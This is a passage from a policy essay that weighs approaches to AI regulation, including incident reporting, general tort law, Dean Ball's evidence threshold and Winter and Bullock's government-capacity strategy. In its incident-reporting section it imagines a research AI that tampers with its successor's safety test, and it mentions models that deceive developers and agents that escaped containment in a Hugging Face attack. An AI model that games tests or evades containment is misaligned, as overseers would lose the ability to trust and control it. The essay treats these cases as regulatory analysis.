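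An agreement can also be too vague to settle much, as when the parties agree only that developers should "ensure responsible AI development". Stix and Maas contrast that phrase with a certification scheme that names the safety tests a product must pass. Their proposal is therefore most useful for getting a specific law passed, and less useful to legislators who later have to revise that law and need to know its purpose.

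### What the first frame leaves out

Legislators who begin with present harms also choose a way of describing them, and later harms may not fit that description. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have mostly chosen risk regulation, which has companies or officials assess what might go wrong and reduce the danger. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that this approach comes with "policy baggage" from the fields where it began.

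Under risk regulation, officials usually assume that people will use a technology and try to fix its problems so that they can. A rule about how to deploy a system safely leaves little room to decide that nobody should build it. The approach also gives more weight to harms that officials can count. When American regulators had to turn animal studies of carcinogens in food into limits for people, they used a factor of one hundred, which looked scientific but was largely a policy choice. Dignity and fairness are harder to quantify, as are dangers nobody has thought of yet.

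Risk rules also often give injured people no compensation. Regulators then go without the stream of court cases that might have shown them where a rule was failing. They can try to keep the rules up to date in other ways, but Kaminski warns that the companies they regulate may come to control the process.

She adds that the same tool can serve different purposes depending on its origin. American environmental law requires the government to publish an impact assessment before a project starts, so the public can debate it. A company that assesses its own risks writes mainly for its managers, and may be less candid if it knows outsiders will read the result. SB 53 combines both approaches, since companies plan for their own risks and then publish the plan. A later legislature that wanted officials to approve training runs would still have to build most of the approval system from scratch.

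The EU AI Act and President Biden's since-rescinded Executive Order 14110 both concentrate on measurable risks. In *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), Gilad Abiri argues that they neglect the effect of chatbots on public debate, including the danger that each user will receive a version of the truth that suits them. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) found more broadly that the training, outputs and supply chain of generative AI do not fit the assumptions behind existing rules.

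Advocates of present rules can reply that Kaminski is criticising one legal tool and that lawmakers have others. She names conditional licensing, liability and design mandates as tools they have neglected. All three can apply to systems that exist now, and Arbel and colleagues want the first two. In a shorter Lawfare piece, *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, Kaminski also grants that risk regulation seems in many ways a good fit. AI harms often occur at scale, are hard to trace to a cause and may not have happened yet, so they are hard to address through an ordinary lawsuit. Rules written in advance also frame the problem in ways that can leave harms out. A ban on superintelligence, for example, describes the danger as one very capable system, so it could miss a harm that arises from many weaker ones.

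The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) concludes that interventions work better the more precisely policymakers identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. A duty meant to address present and future harms at once may be too vague to identify either precisely. Legislators can partly solve this in a red-teaming rule by requiring separate tests for abusive text and for help with weapons, since an audit without specified tests could check every harm only superficially.

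### Whether a weak law uses up attention

Early laws can also fail by letting politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem. A symbolic law gives its sponsors something to announce while changing little, and opponents can point to it when someone proposes a stronger one. The first American cigarette warning, which Bommasani and colleagues use as a case study, partly fits this pattern. In 1966, two years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer, companies had to start printing a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". They had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning. They also fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones, and the federal rule displaced stronger efforts by the states.

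Congress did strengthen the warning in 1970 and ban cigarette advertising on radio and television, but the earlier, weak law held the states back in the meantime. A mild AI law may likewise do the most harm if it stops other governments from passing a strict one, so preemption clauses like the one in the original FRONTIER Act deserve close attention.

Arbel and colleagues think that getting AI onto the agenda is the hard step and that a society that recognises one danger from AI will more readily recognise others. They cite research which found that people who experienced the effects of climate change were more likely to change their opinion about it. That is evidence about individuals, whereas legislatures must also divide limited time among competing issues. The record of AI laws is encouraging but short. After California enacted SB 53, Illinois went further and required independent audits.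 But Illinois has a different legislature, so its law does not show that legislators who pass a mild rule will later pass a stronger one.

### Incident reporting for a chatbot and for an AI researcher

Looking at a single duty, such as incident reporting, is the easiest way to see how much of a present rule carries over to future systems. Bommasani and colleagues divide incident reporting into four choices: which events count, what a report contains, who files it and who receives it.

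In one hypothetical case, a chatbot tells several users to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and they end up in hospital. In another, an AI system that designs and runs experiments inside its developer's laboratory alters the program that scores its successor, so that the successor passes a safety test it should have failed. The system has no outside users, and the altered test injures nobody.

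| Choice | Chatbot | Autonomous research system |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Injury to users | Tampering with a test, without injury |
| Contents | The conversations, the model version and the harm | Records of experiments and code changes, perhaps over weeks |
| Who files | The developer, users or doctors | The developer or one of its employees |
| Who receives | A health or consumer agency | A body with AI expertise and secure files |

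Much of a reporting system built for today's AI would also work for future AI. The legal duty to report, the secure channel, the standard form and the officials who have read enough reports to notice an unusual one all carry over. A promise of confidentiality, like the one NASA gives people who report aviation safety incidents, carries over too.

A trigger that depends on injury carries over badly from the chatbot to the research system. Bommasani and colleagues advise regulators to start with a narrow set of harms and widen it as they study the reports, because broad criteria can make the important cases hard to find. This approach suits the chatbot, whose failures are likely to be frequent and mostly small, but the research system's first failure to injure anyone might be a catastrophe. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round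 controls, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The tampering might therefore qualify even though it hurt nobody. The painkiller case probably would not, although it involves the kind of product that companies sell today.

Detection also changes. Bommasani and colleagues propose combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, but no user would see the altered test. Only the developer's own monitoring or an employee willing to speak could reveal it, so the law would have to rely much more on record-keeping and whistleblowers. Compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and Bommasani and colleagues expect better results where the reporter shares the regulator's interest in the problem. But a company in a hurry to finish its next model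 may not want to look for evidence that its safety results are worthless.

SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident. That may be reasonable for a chatbot, which the developer can correct or withdraw in the meantime. But the research system's successor could be running its own experiments before the report was due. Even if the Office of Emergency Services heard in time, it would have no power under SB 53 to stop the system.

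## The case for relying on general law and waiting for evidence

Both positions described so far call for AI statutes, but sceptics doubt that a statute should come first. Some think general law, such as the rules on negligence and fraud, can cope with almost any technology, so legislatures will seldom need a law specific to AI. Others expect AI to need its own laws, but would pass them only on strong evidence of a particular risk. A serious accident might persuade someone who is waiting for evidence, whereas someone who trusts general law will first ask whether the victim can sue.

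### How general law would treat AI harms

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, argues at length for general law. He worries more about how hasty laws will affect new technology than about the technology's effect on the law.

One of Dickinson's examples is a chatbot that defames someone. ChatGPT produced a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. In 2025 the American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, alleging that its model had falsely placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Defamation law does not require a human author. The claimant must show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, which now usually means being at least careless. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a telephone directory that had printed a repair shop's slogan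 as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". Dickinson would hold a chatbot's developer liable if a better available design would have prevented the statement, or if the developer learned of the statement and kept publishing it when it could have corrected it.

Courts can apply these rules to chatbots, though victims may still lose. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who saw the claim had not believed it and OpenAI warned users about errors. Meta settled with Starbuck the same year, so no court decided how much care the company had owed him.

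Dickinson's main consumer-law example is the "dark pattern", a web design that pushes people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a countdown timer for a sale that never ends. The common law of fraud covers deliberate misrepresentation in pictures as well as words. Federal and state consumer laws also cover deceptive practices, even without proof of intent, and contract law protects a buyer who was given a promise about how a product would perform. Dickinson mentions deepfakes mainly to criticise the states that have legislated on them, but his approach extends easily to them because liability would depend on what the faker did, not on the tool used.

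| Use of the fake | Existing claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice persuades an accountant to transfer money | Fraud | Finding the caller |
| A video shows a shopkeeper taking a bribe | Defamation | Proving that the publisher was at fault |
| A film star appears to endorse a diet pill | Consumer protection | Sellers who close and reopen under another name |
| A student shares a sexual image of a classmate, labelled as fake | Invasion of privacy or infliction of emotional distress | Getting every copy taken down |

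General law leaves a gap in the last case. The victim could seek damages from the student, but a 1996 federal statute largely protects websites from claims over what their users post. Congress responded in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Dickinson could fairly reply that the 1996 statute is itself technology-specific.

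### When nobody can find the fault

Dickinson admits that some AI accidents will be hard to trace. A driverless car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and investigators might be unable to say whether the code, the training data or some interaction between systems caused the swerve. Courts could leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance. They could instead make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, or presume carelessness and let the manufacturer rebut the presumption. A court let a case against Toyota over sudden acceleration go ahead even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the particular software bug.

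Another option comes from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone who does the same task, human or machine. Suppose that people do 80% of the driving and cause four injuries per million miles, while automated cars do the rest and cause two. Weighted by miles, the average is

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6

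A car model that causes three injuries per million miles would pass at first. Once automated cars do 80% of the driving, the average falls to 2.4, so the same model fails. The standard tightens without anyone amending a statute. But this works only for harms common enough to average, so it would not help with a disaster that has never happened.

### Why Dickinson would not add a statute

Dickinson's first reason for caution about adding AI rules to general law comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and often hard to put into words. To regulate driverless cars well, legislators would need to know how the sensors work and how much risk people in each town would accept for convenience. Dickinson points out that researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is healthy, even though the question has drawn interest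 for at least a century. If legislators base rules for generative AI on a guess, everyone has to obey those rules even when the guess is wrong.

This is a good argument against rules that trade off many people's preferences, such as a ban on deceptive political videos that might also deter parody. It is weaker against rules on extreme dangers. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a technical question that testers can partly answer, and almost nobody wants models to give that help. Judges also lack the knowledge scattered among many people. They benefit from ruling on a real dispute with known facts, but they hear mostly from the parties in front of them.

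Dickinson also expects the largest companies to shape any statute, since legislators need their expertise and each company has more at stake than any single voter. His main example is California's privacy act of 2018. The legislature rushed to pass it to head off a ballot initiative funded by a property developer, and industry lobbyists helped soften it. Large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Dickinson grants that the act still gave users meaningful new rights, so the example shows a drawback of legislating, but not that California should have done nothing. Large companies also have advantages in court, where they can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a helpful precedent.

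Dickinson's remaining argument is that rules ossify, or become too hard to update. American agencies must produce so much analysis, and expect so many lawsuits, that they often avoid changing their rules. He therefore prefers broad standards such as "reasonable care", which a court can apply to facts that nobody foresaw. But people may not know what a standard requires. From 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required drivers only to be reasonable and prudent. The state's supreme court struck the rule down for vagueness in 1998. A legislature can also write a standard into a statute, as California partly did in SB 53 by letting each company draft its own safety plan. Ossification is therefore a reason to keep AI statutes general, but only a weak reason not to pass any.

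### Permissionless innovation

Dickinson takes his default rule from Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer calls the rule "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may build and sell a new technology without asking first. His essay on AI policy under Presidents Obama and Trump traces this approach to the 1990s, when the Clinton administration declared that the private sector should lead the development of the internet. Under this approach, he says, search engines and smartphones were "born free". He writes that Obama and Trump both relied on soft law, meaning guidance and voluntary standards, before binding rules. For example, the Transportation Department issued its advice on driverless cars in numbered versions, like software.

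Officials can revise soft law quickly, but companies can ignore it. The Federation of American Scientists objects to the voluntary risk assessments in Executive Order 14409 for this reason, since companies face no legal penalty for departing from them.

Dickinson would let innovation proceed "unless and until it demonstrably causes harm". According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer would make an exception for a technology that poses "a concrete, near-term threat". A threat can be concrete before it has injured anyone, so Thierer's exception, unlike Dickinson's, could allow a law before any harm occurs.

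Thierer also wants legislation. He proposed a pause in new AI rules in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), and later told a House subcommittee that Congress needed to "act promptly" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer, 2025). If such a pause bound the states, they could not respond to a new danger until the pause ended, so Congress would be making an early choice about systems that nobody has seen.

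### Dean Ball's change of position

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, shares many of these worries but came to support a statute. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his big concern was locking society into a "suboptimal dynamic".

In *How I Approach AI Policy* (Hyperdimensional, September 2025), Ball writes that he sometimes lets an uncertain forecast affect his own life, but wants much more confidence before recommending a policy that places real burdens on other people. In the meantime he favours "no regrets" measures, which would be useful whether or not transformative AI arrives.

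In 2024 this standard led Ball to oppose SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. He already suspected that AI models would soon create new biological and cyber risks, but was not confident about when or in what form. He said models were still poor at deliberate reasoning, meaning reflecting on an answer, catching mistakes and backtracking, and he publicly promised to change his position if they became good at it. OpenAI then released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. After a few weeks of experiments, Ball decided it had the ability he had described, and a year later he supported SB 53.

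Legislators could learn from his approach. He specified the evidence he was waiting for before he saw it, which made it harder to demand stronger evidence later. He also chose a capability as his trigger, one that could be met before anyone was hurt.

This was an imperfect test, however. SB 53 imposes lighter requirements than SB 1047, so Ball might have preferred it even if OpenAI had never released o1. Better reasoning is also only indirect evidence of danger, and Ball had to infer that models with it would be able to help with weapons or hacking. He both set the condition and judged whether a model had met it. A legislature would have to appoint someone else to judge, and companies would have a great deal of money at stake in the decision.

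Ball's method also takes time. OpenAI released o1 less than three weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 took effect more than 15 months after o1's release. That was quick for a legislature, since California already had a bill to revise and a senator willing to sponsor it. Anyone who copies the method should choose a trigger that is likely to precede the danger by at least the time it takes to pass a law and bring it into force.

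Ball favors waiting because he thinks regulation is path dependent, and he notes that SB 1047's compute thresholds were out of date before the bill was vetoed. But he also expects AI politics to become coarser and less connected to reality. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that legislators who wait may have a better idea of what to do but be less able to pass it.

### Harms that courts cannot repair

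General law works best when the victim can find a defendant with enough money to pay. Suppose a company worth $2 billion runs an experiment that could do $100 billion of damage. It can lose no more than $2 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to care about only 2% of the harm. A criminal who downloads a free model may own nothing worth taking, and the police may never find him. Dickinson recommends private insurance for accidents that are nobody's fault, but insurance spreads a loss without reversing it.

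This objection succeeds against leaving catastrophic risks to tort law, but it is much weaker against Dickinson's treatment of everyday harms, because a company like Meta could pay a defamation judgment many times over.

### Courts and presidents also set precedents

Leaving AI to the courts would still create precedents that constrain later cases. In his history of elevators, Dickinson praises American courts for applying ordinary rules of reasonable care, while legislatures added oddities such as a Minnesota law that required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But in one case he cites, from 1895, Wisconsin's highest court threw out a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with it. That rule protected the makers of most products until New York's highest court abandoned it in 1916, in a case about a Buick with a defective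 wheel, and some other states took decades to follow.

An early ruling on chatbots could last a long time. If more courts decide that a warning about errors helps to protect the developer, companies will design their products around that rule, and later victims will have to argue against it. Legislatures might not choose any better, but leaving the choice to judges does not avoid path dependence.

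Presidents may also act when no statute tells them how. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House intervened over the deployment of Mythos, an Anthropic model with abilities relevant to national security. The government had no specific authority to block a model and no set thresholds for doing so, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Dickinson wants the government to follow publicly known rules and enforce them consistently, so by his own standards this is worse than many statutes. Ball did not welcome a more formal approach either. Hashim writes in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that when President Trump signed an executive order on AI with a 30-day review period, Ball was "fairly confident this is a mistake".

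### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy unlimited nuclear weapons. They think transformative AI would probably have military uses of similar importance, so governments will have to regulate it to some extent. In their view, people who would leave AI to the market usually assume it will not become that powerful.

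The comparison counts against the view that general law is enough for every technology. Dickinson makes the weaker claim that technology-specific laws are rarely necessary, but his worked examples involve harms that a court can value in money, and he says little about how to recognise when a specific law is needed.

The argument is much weaker against Ball. Winter and Bullock concede that detailed rules on nuclear weapons would probably have been foolish before anyone was developing them. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the United States used the bomb. It could wait because the government had built the bomb and already controlled it. Private companies are building advanced AI, so a government that waited as long would have to take control of something other people owned.

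### Whether the incidents of 2026 are enough

By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). The best known was the July attack on Hugging Face.

Taken literally, that attack meets Dickinson's condition, because the agents did demonstrable harm to a company. But he always asks next which general principle applies, and negligence is an obvious candidate. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI, which is easy to find and able to pay. The attack therefore gives him little reason to support a new statute. It is hard to say what would persuade him, other than a disaster too large for any defendant to pay for.

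Thierer's condition is easier to meet, because containment failures at four organisations are good evidence of a concrete, near-term threat. He could still prefer a narrow rule on how companies isolate their test systems over a broad law on AI safety.

Ball supported SB 53 before the attack, so for him the attack bears mainly on what should come next. He expects AI to need very different policy once it can pursue goals over long periods and learn continually from experience, and in 2025 he guessed that such systems would first appear between 2029 and 2035. The attack is some evidence that AI can pursue goals over long periods, but little evidence that it can learn continually. Ball had also forecast that by the end of 2026 malicious people would be using AI to hack in ways that ordinary Americans noticed. The Hugging Face attack does not fit that forecast, because nobody ordered it.

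*On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball worked in 2025, called the attack an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue". It added that the agents had not copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. Some opponents of state AI laws had begun to rethink the debate before July. Kevin Frazier, who had earlier joined Thierer in urging Congress to preempt state laws, argued in May in *The End of the AI Binary* (2026) that the split between "accelerationists" and "doomers" had collapsed.

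Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the attack exposed "a huge blind spot in AI policy". Relying on general law creates a blind spot too, because tort law does not normally require a company to announce a failure that injured nobody. People who want to wait for evidence therefore have good reason to support a reporting duty like the one in SB 53, because without one the companies can largely decide whether that evidence becomes public.

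## The case for building government capacity first

A reporting duty is of little use unless someone in government can understand the reports and act on them. Advocates of government capacity would start by hiring those people and giving them access to information. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, call their version of this strategy "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, while acquiring the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later.

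### Four assumptions

The argument for building government capacity first starts from four assumptions. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to govern it. A technology of that importance, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

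Each assumption counts against an alternative. If transformative AI could arrive within ten years, governments can't ignore it. If nobody knows what form it will take, detailed rules written now will probably be wrong. If some oversight is inevitable, governments can't leave AI to the market permanently. If capacity takes years to build, they can't wait for an obvious danger before starting. The remaining option is to prepare to regulate without yet regulating much. The argument doesn't depend heavily on the date, and Bullock (2026) restated it in July with a horizon of about 15 years.

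Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could accept all four assumptions and still want the ban, because not knowing what a system will do is also a reason not to build it. Winter and Bullock reply that authoritarian states would continue the research, and that advanced AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They add that a ban has no realistic chance of passing soon, so people who want one should support building government capacity in the meantime.

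### How long institutions take to build

The assumption about lead times is the easiest to check. Winter and Bullock say it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. Britain was somewhat quicker. It announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023, and the institute that grew out of it published its first test results in May 2024.

The United States has moved more slowly, except where the government already had the legal power it needed. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and less than three months later the Commerce Department used a 1950 statute to send AI developers a compulsory survey. The department didn't propose a permanent reporting rule until September 2024, and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These cases suggest that lead times depend on money and political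 support as well as on how hard the work is.

### The 5 percent argument

Winter and Bullock's aim of keeping options open is moderate, but their strategy is radical because they would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. Companies would face only small burdens, because Winter and Bullock think slower innovation is the only downside governments should worry about.

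They argue that even if the money spent on a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation". The implied sum is

0.05 × B = 1,000 × C

where B is the benefit if the measure helps and C is its cost. B must therefore be 20,000 times C. For a testing centre that costs $100 million, that means a benefit of $2 trillion, or roughly a fifteenth of what the American economy produces in a year. Preventing a catastrophe could be worth that much, but "some positive impact" might be worth far less. The case for spending doesn't need such a large number, though. The centre would break even with a 5% chance of a $2 billion benefit.

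The sum also assumes that the other 95% of cases do no harm. If a measure has a probability h of causing a harm H, it is worth adopting only if

0.05 × B − h × H > C

Suppose the possible harm is also $2 trillion. With a 4% chance of harm, the expected net benefit is still $20 billion, far more than the centre costs. With a 5% chance, the expected benefit and harm cancel out, and the measure isn't worth paying anything for. When the possible benefit and harm are this large, a measure's cost hardly matters, and its value depends almost entirely on whether it is more likely to help than to harm.

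Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, and government capacity could do harm. For example, a government file of AI companies' secrets would attract spies, and a testing centre that wrongly cleared a dangerous model could make everyone else less careful. The calculation also doesn't help choose between measures, because almost any of them would pass. That choice matters because expert staff and time in Congress are scarce even when money is available.

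### What each measure would provide

Under reporting requirements, companies give an agency information in confidence, so they can include details that would help a competitor or a criminal. No federal statute currently requires such reports on frontier models. Transparency requirements, like those in California's SB 53, make companies publish information that is less sensitive, so academics and campaigners can look for problems that officials missed. Winter and Bullock want both, but they would leave reporting to the federal government because most states lack the means to handle secret technical material. They would then add audits, so that someone outside the company checks whether its safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

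Whistleblower protection would help a government learn what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 protects disclosures about catastrophic risk, but only by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address it. Other Californian workers are protected if they report a breach of the law, but a dangerous act may be legal. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and releasing a similar model without warning would probably have broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover employees who tell an agency about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no one has broken the law.

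Information sharing would get warnings to the officials who can use them. A testing centre might discover that a model can attack power stations. The energy regulator would need to know too, and setting up a secure channel during an emergency is slow. Winter and Bullock also propose telling AI companies clearly that exchanging certain safety information does not violate antitrust law. As an example of sharing between governments, they point to the British and American testing bodies, which have shared results and tested models together before release.

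Government testing gives officials evidence that does not come from the developer, and practice they would need if they later had to decide whether a model was safe to release. American testers now depend on companies' consent. Winter and Bullock would start with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, giving it a permanent basis in law, a wider mandate and more money. They would also subsidise independent testers such as METR.

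Securing model weights preserves a government's power to act at all. A company can delay releasing a model it finds dangerous, but the delay achieves little once a foreign intelligence service has a copy. Winter and Bullock want detailed voluntary standards for physical and computer security, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts, as the Defense Department does with some of its suppliers. Agencies could also share intelligence about who is trying to steal the weights.

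Building government capacity requires people who could earn many times more at an AI company. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They also suggest that the government hire more experts than current rules require, so that the extra staff would be free in a crisis.

### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

Winter and Bullock's example of a light burden is the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) but never finished. They say it would have required about five companies to each send the department one email every few months. The proposed rule would have required more than that, though the burden would still have been small.

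A company would have had to notify the department each quarter if it planned to use more than 10^26 operations in a training run within the next six months. The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster could reach the training threshold in about 12 days, so the department would have known who was able to train a frontier model as well as who intended to.

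After receiving a company's email, the department would have replied with questions about the training run, protection against theft, ownership of the weights and the results of red teaming, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds and that the work would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. If five companies were over the thresholds, each would have spent an average of 1,000 hours a year, or about half of one employee's working year. At $200 an hour, the total cost to the industry would have been $1 million a year.

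The rule would have given the government notice of a training run before it began, which SB 53's incident reports do not. According to Winter and Bullock, the affected companies did not object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to how often they would report and stressed that the information must be kept secure. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed to secure military supplies. The rule's main weakness was that it depended on an executive order, so a new president could end it without Congress. Capacity meant to last until transformative AI arrives would therefore need a statute.

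### New legal institutions

Winter and Bullock mostly want to strengthen kinds of agency that already exist. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that transformative AI will disrupt the legal methods that ordinary regulation depends on. A car regulator can buy a car, take it apart and use well-understood physics to predict how it will behave in a crash. Regulators can't do this with a frontier model, because its developer keeps the methods secret, training a similar model would cost tens of millions of dollars, and there is no science for predicting what it will do.

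To bring a lawsuit, a claimant needs to know whom to sue and where to send the papers. If someone tells an AI agent to start a business, and the agent spends several days signing contracts on its own, a supplier with an unpaid bill may not be able to find out who is responsible.

Hadfield proposes that legislatures create a registry of frontier models, a registry of AI agents and a market of licensed private regulators. To register a model, its developer would confidentially tell the government the model's size, training data, known risks and how it was tested. The model would not have to meet any safety standard. But commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could take a model off the market by suspending its registration. This is a much stronger power than the Commerce Department would have had, though it would do little about copies that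 criminals had already downloaded.

The agent registry would link each AI agent to a person or company that a court could hold liable. Hadfield thinks the law may eventually let agents own property and answer lawsuits in their own names, as companies do. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI, so legislators there would have to change them first.

Hadfield developed the idea of regulatory markets with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set a required outcome, such as that a model must not make building a biological weapon easier than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators would compete to work out the tests and safeguards, and every AI company would have to hire one of them. Hadfield hopes this would attract private investment into testing methods that agencies can't develop themselves. Her closest existing example is the Financial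 Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision, although it has no competitors.

An AI company that chooses and pays its own regulator may prefer a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of risky mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies, which gave those securities top grades. Hadfield answers that a private regulator whose methods failed would lose its licence and all its business. That threat should work for failures that happen often enough to count, such as bias in hiring software, but a government might not discover that a test for biological weapons was bad until after an attack. Hadfield accepts that the whole design depends on the government's ability to supervise the private regulators, so the government would need many of the experts Winter and Bullock want it to hire.

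### Government testing in 2026

The American testing centre has far less money than this strategy requires. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. A House bill would make it permanent and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because he could not yet say exactly what it would require. Estimates put the British institute's budget at almost six to ten times the American centre's, and Winter and Bullock consider even the British figure far too low.

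The centre has done useful work with this money. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The centre may have reported some privately, but outsiders cannot check this.

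The centre's position weakened during the year. In April the White House removed a new director after four days. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

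### Whether a prepared government would act

A government can have the right experts and still ignore them. The Commerce Department's own testing centre had apparently examined the model days before the department restricted Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that the results had little influence and that the decision resulted from a contest among people close to the president. Neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to act on the centre's findings.

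Winter and Bullock argue that a well-informed government can respond less harshly in an emergency, and that an unprepared one is more likely to seize control of AI development at the last minute. Both claims are plausible, but they assume that decision-makers will use the information, which money for testing does not ensure. Congress could help by requiring officials to consult the centre before they block or approve a model, and to publish its findings where security allows.

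Congress would also have to act if the danger called for powers that no agency has. Winter and Bullock argue against displacing state AI laws too early by noting that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. The same figure counts against their own strategy, since better information won't by itself make Congress pass more laws. They would partly address this by letting agencies update definitions and by writing some duties to take effect only when a specified condition is met.

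### Misuse of reserve powers

Capacity also gives power to officials who may abuse it. Bullock acknowledges that a government given new tools may use them too readily. He can't promise that there will be no abuse, but he and Winter think that reporting, testing and hiring are hard to misuse. They leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use its control over advanced AI to entrench itself or punish its political enemies. Their example is a dispute in which the Defense Department took or threatened measures against Anthropic over the company's position in a contract negotiation. These included shutting it out of defence supply chains and forcing it to change a model, though the same powers might be valuable in a real emergency.

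This answer works well for whistleblower protection, which mainly limits what employers can do. It works less well for Hadfield's model registry, because an official who can suspend a registration can threaten a company's whole business. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by Congress and the White House, but the White House is poorly placed to restrain abuses that serve the president. Independent agencies offer less protection since the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A reader of Bullock's article also objected that such agencies will find it hard to keep expert staff.

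The testing centre faces the same problem. The Associated Press reports that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will soften findings the AI industry dislikes, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

### Whether light laws become a ceiling

A reporting law that places little burden on companies could also become the most that any American government is allowed to require. Winter and Bullock would eventually like one set of federal transparency rules to replace the state ones. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium because it would have displaced state laws without replacing them. In their view, Congress should displace state rules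 on a subject only after deciding how to handle that subject itself.

Under that approach, a federal transparency law would replace California's duty to publish a safety plan but leave Illinois's independent audits alone. Congress could easily draft the law more broadly, as the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act did, since an audit also produces information about risk. Congress passes few laws, so it might take years to strengthen such a law once it passed. Congress could avoid this by making the federal duties a minimum that states may exceed, as Representative Trahan's November outline for the FRONTIER Act proposes.

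## Why rules written for one generation of AI can miss the next

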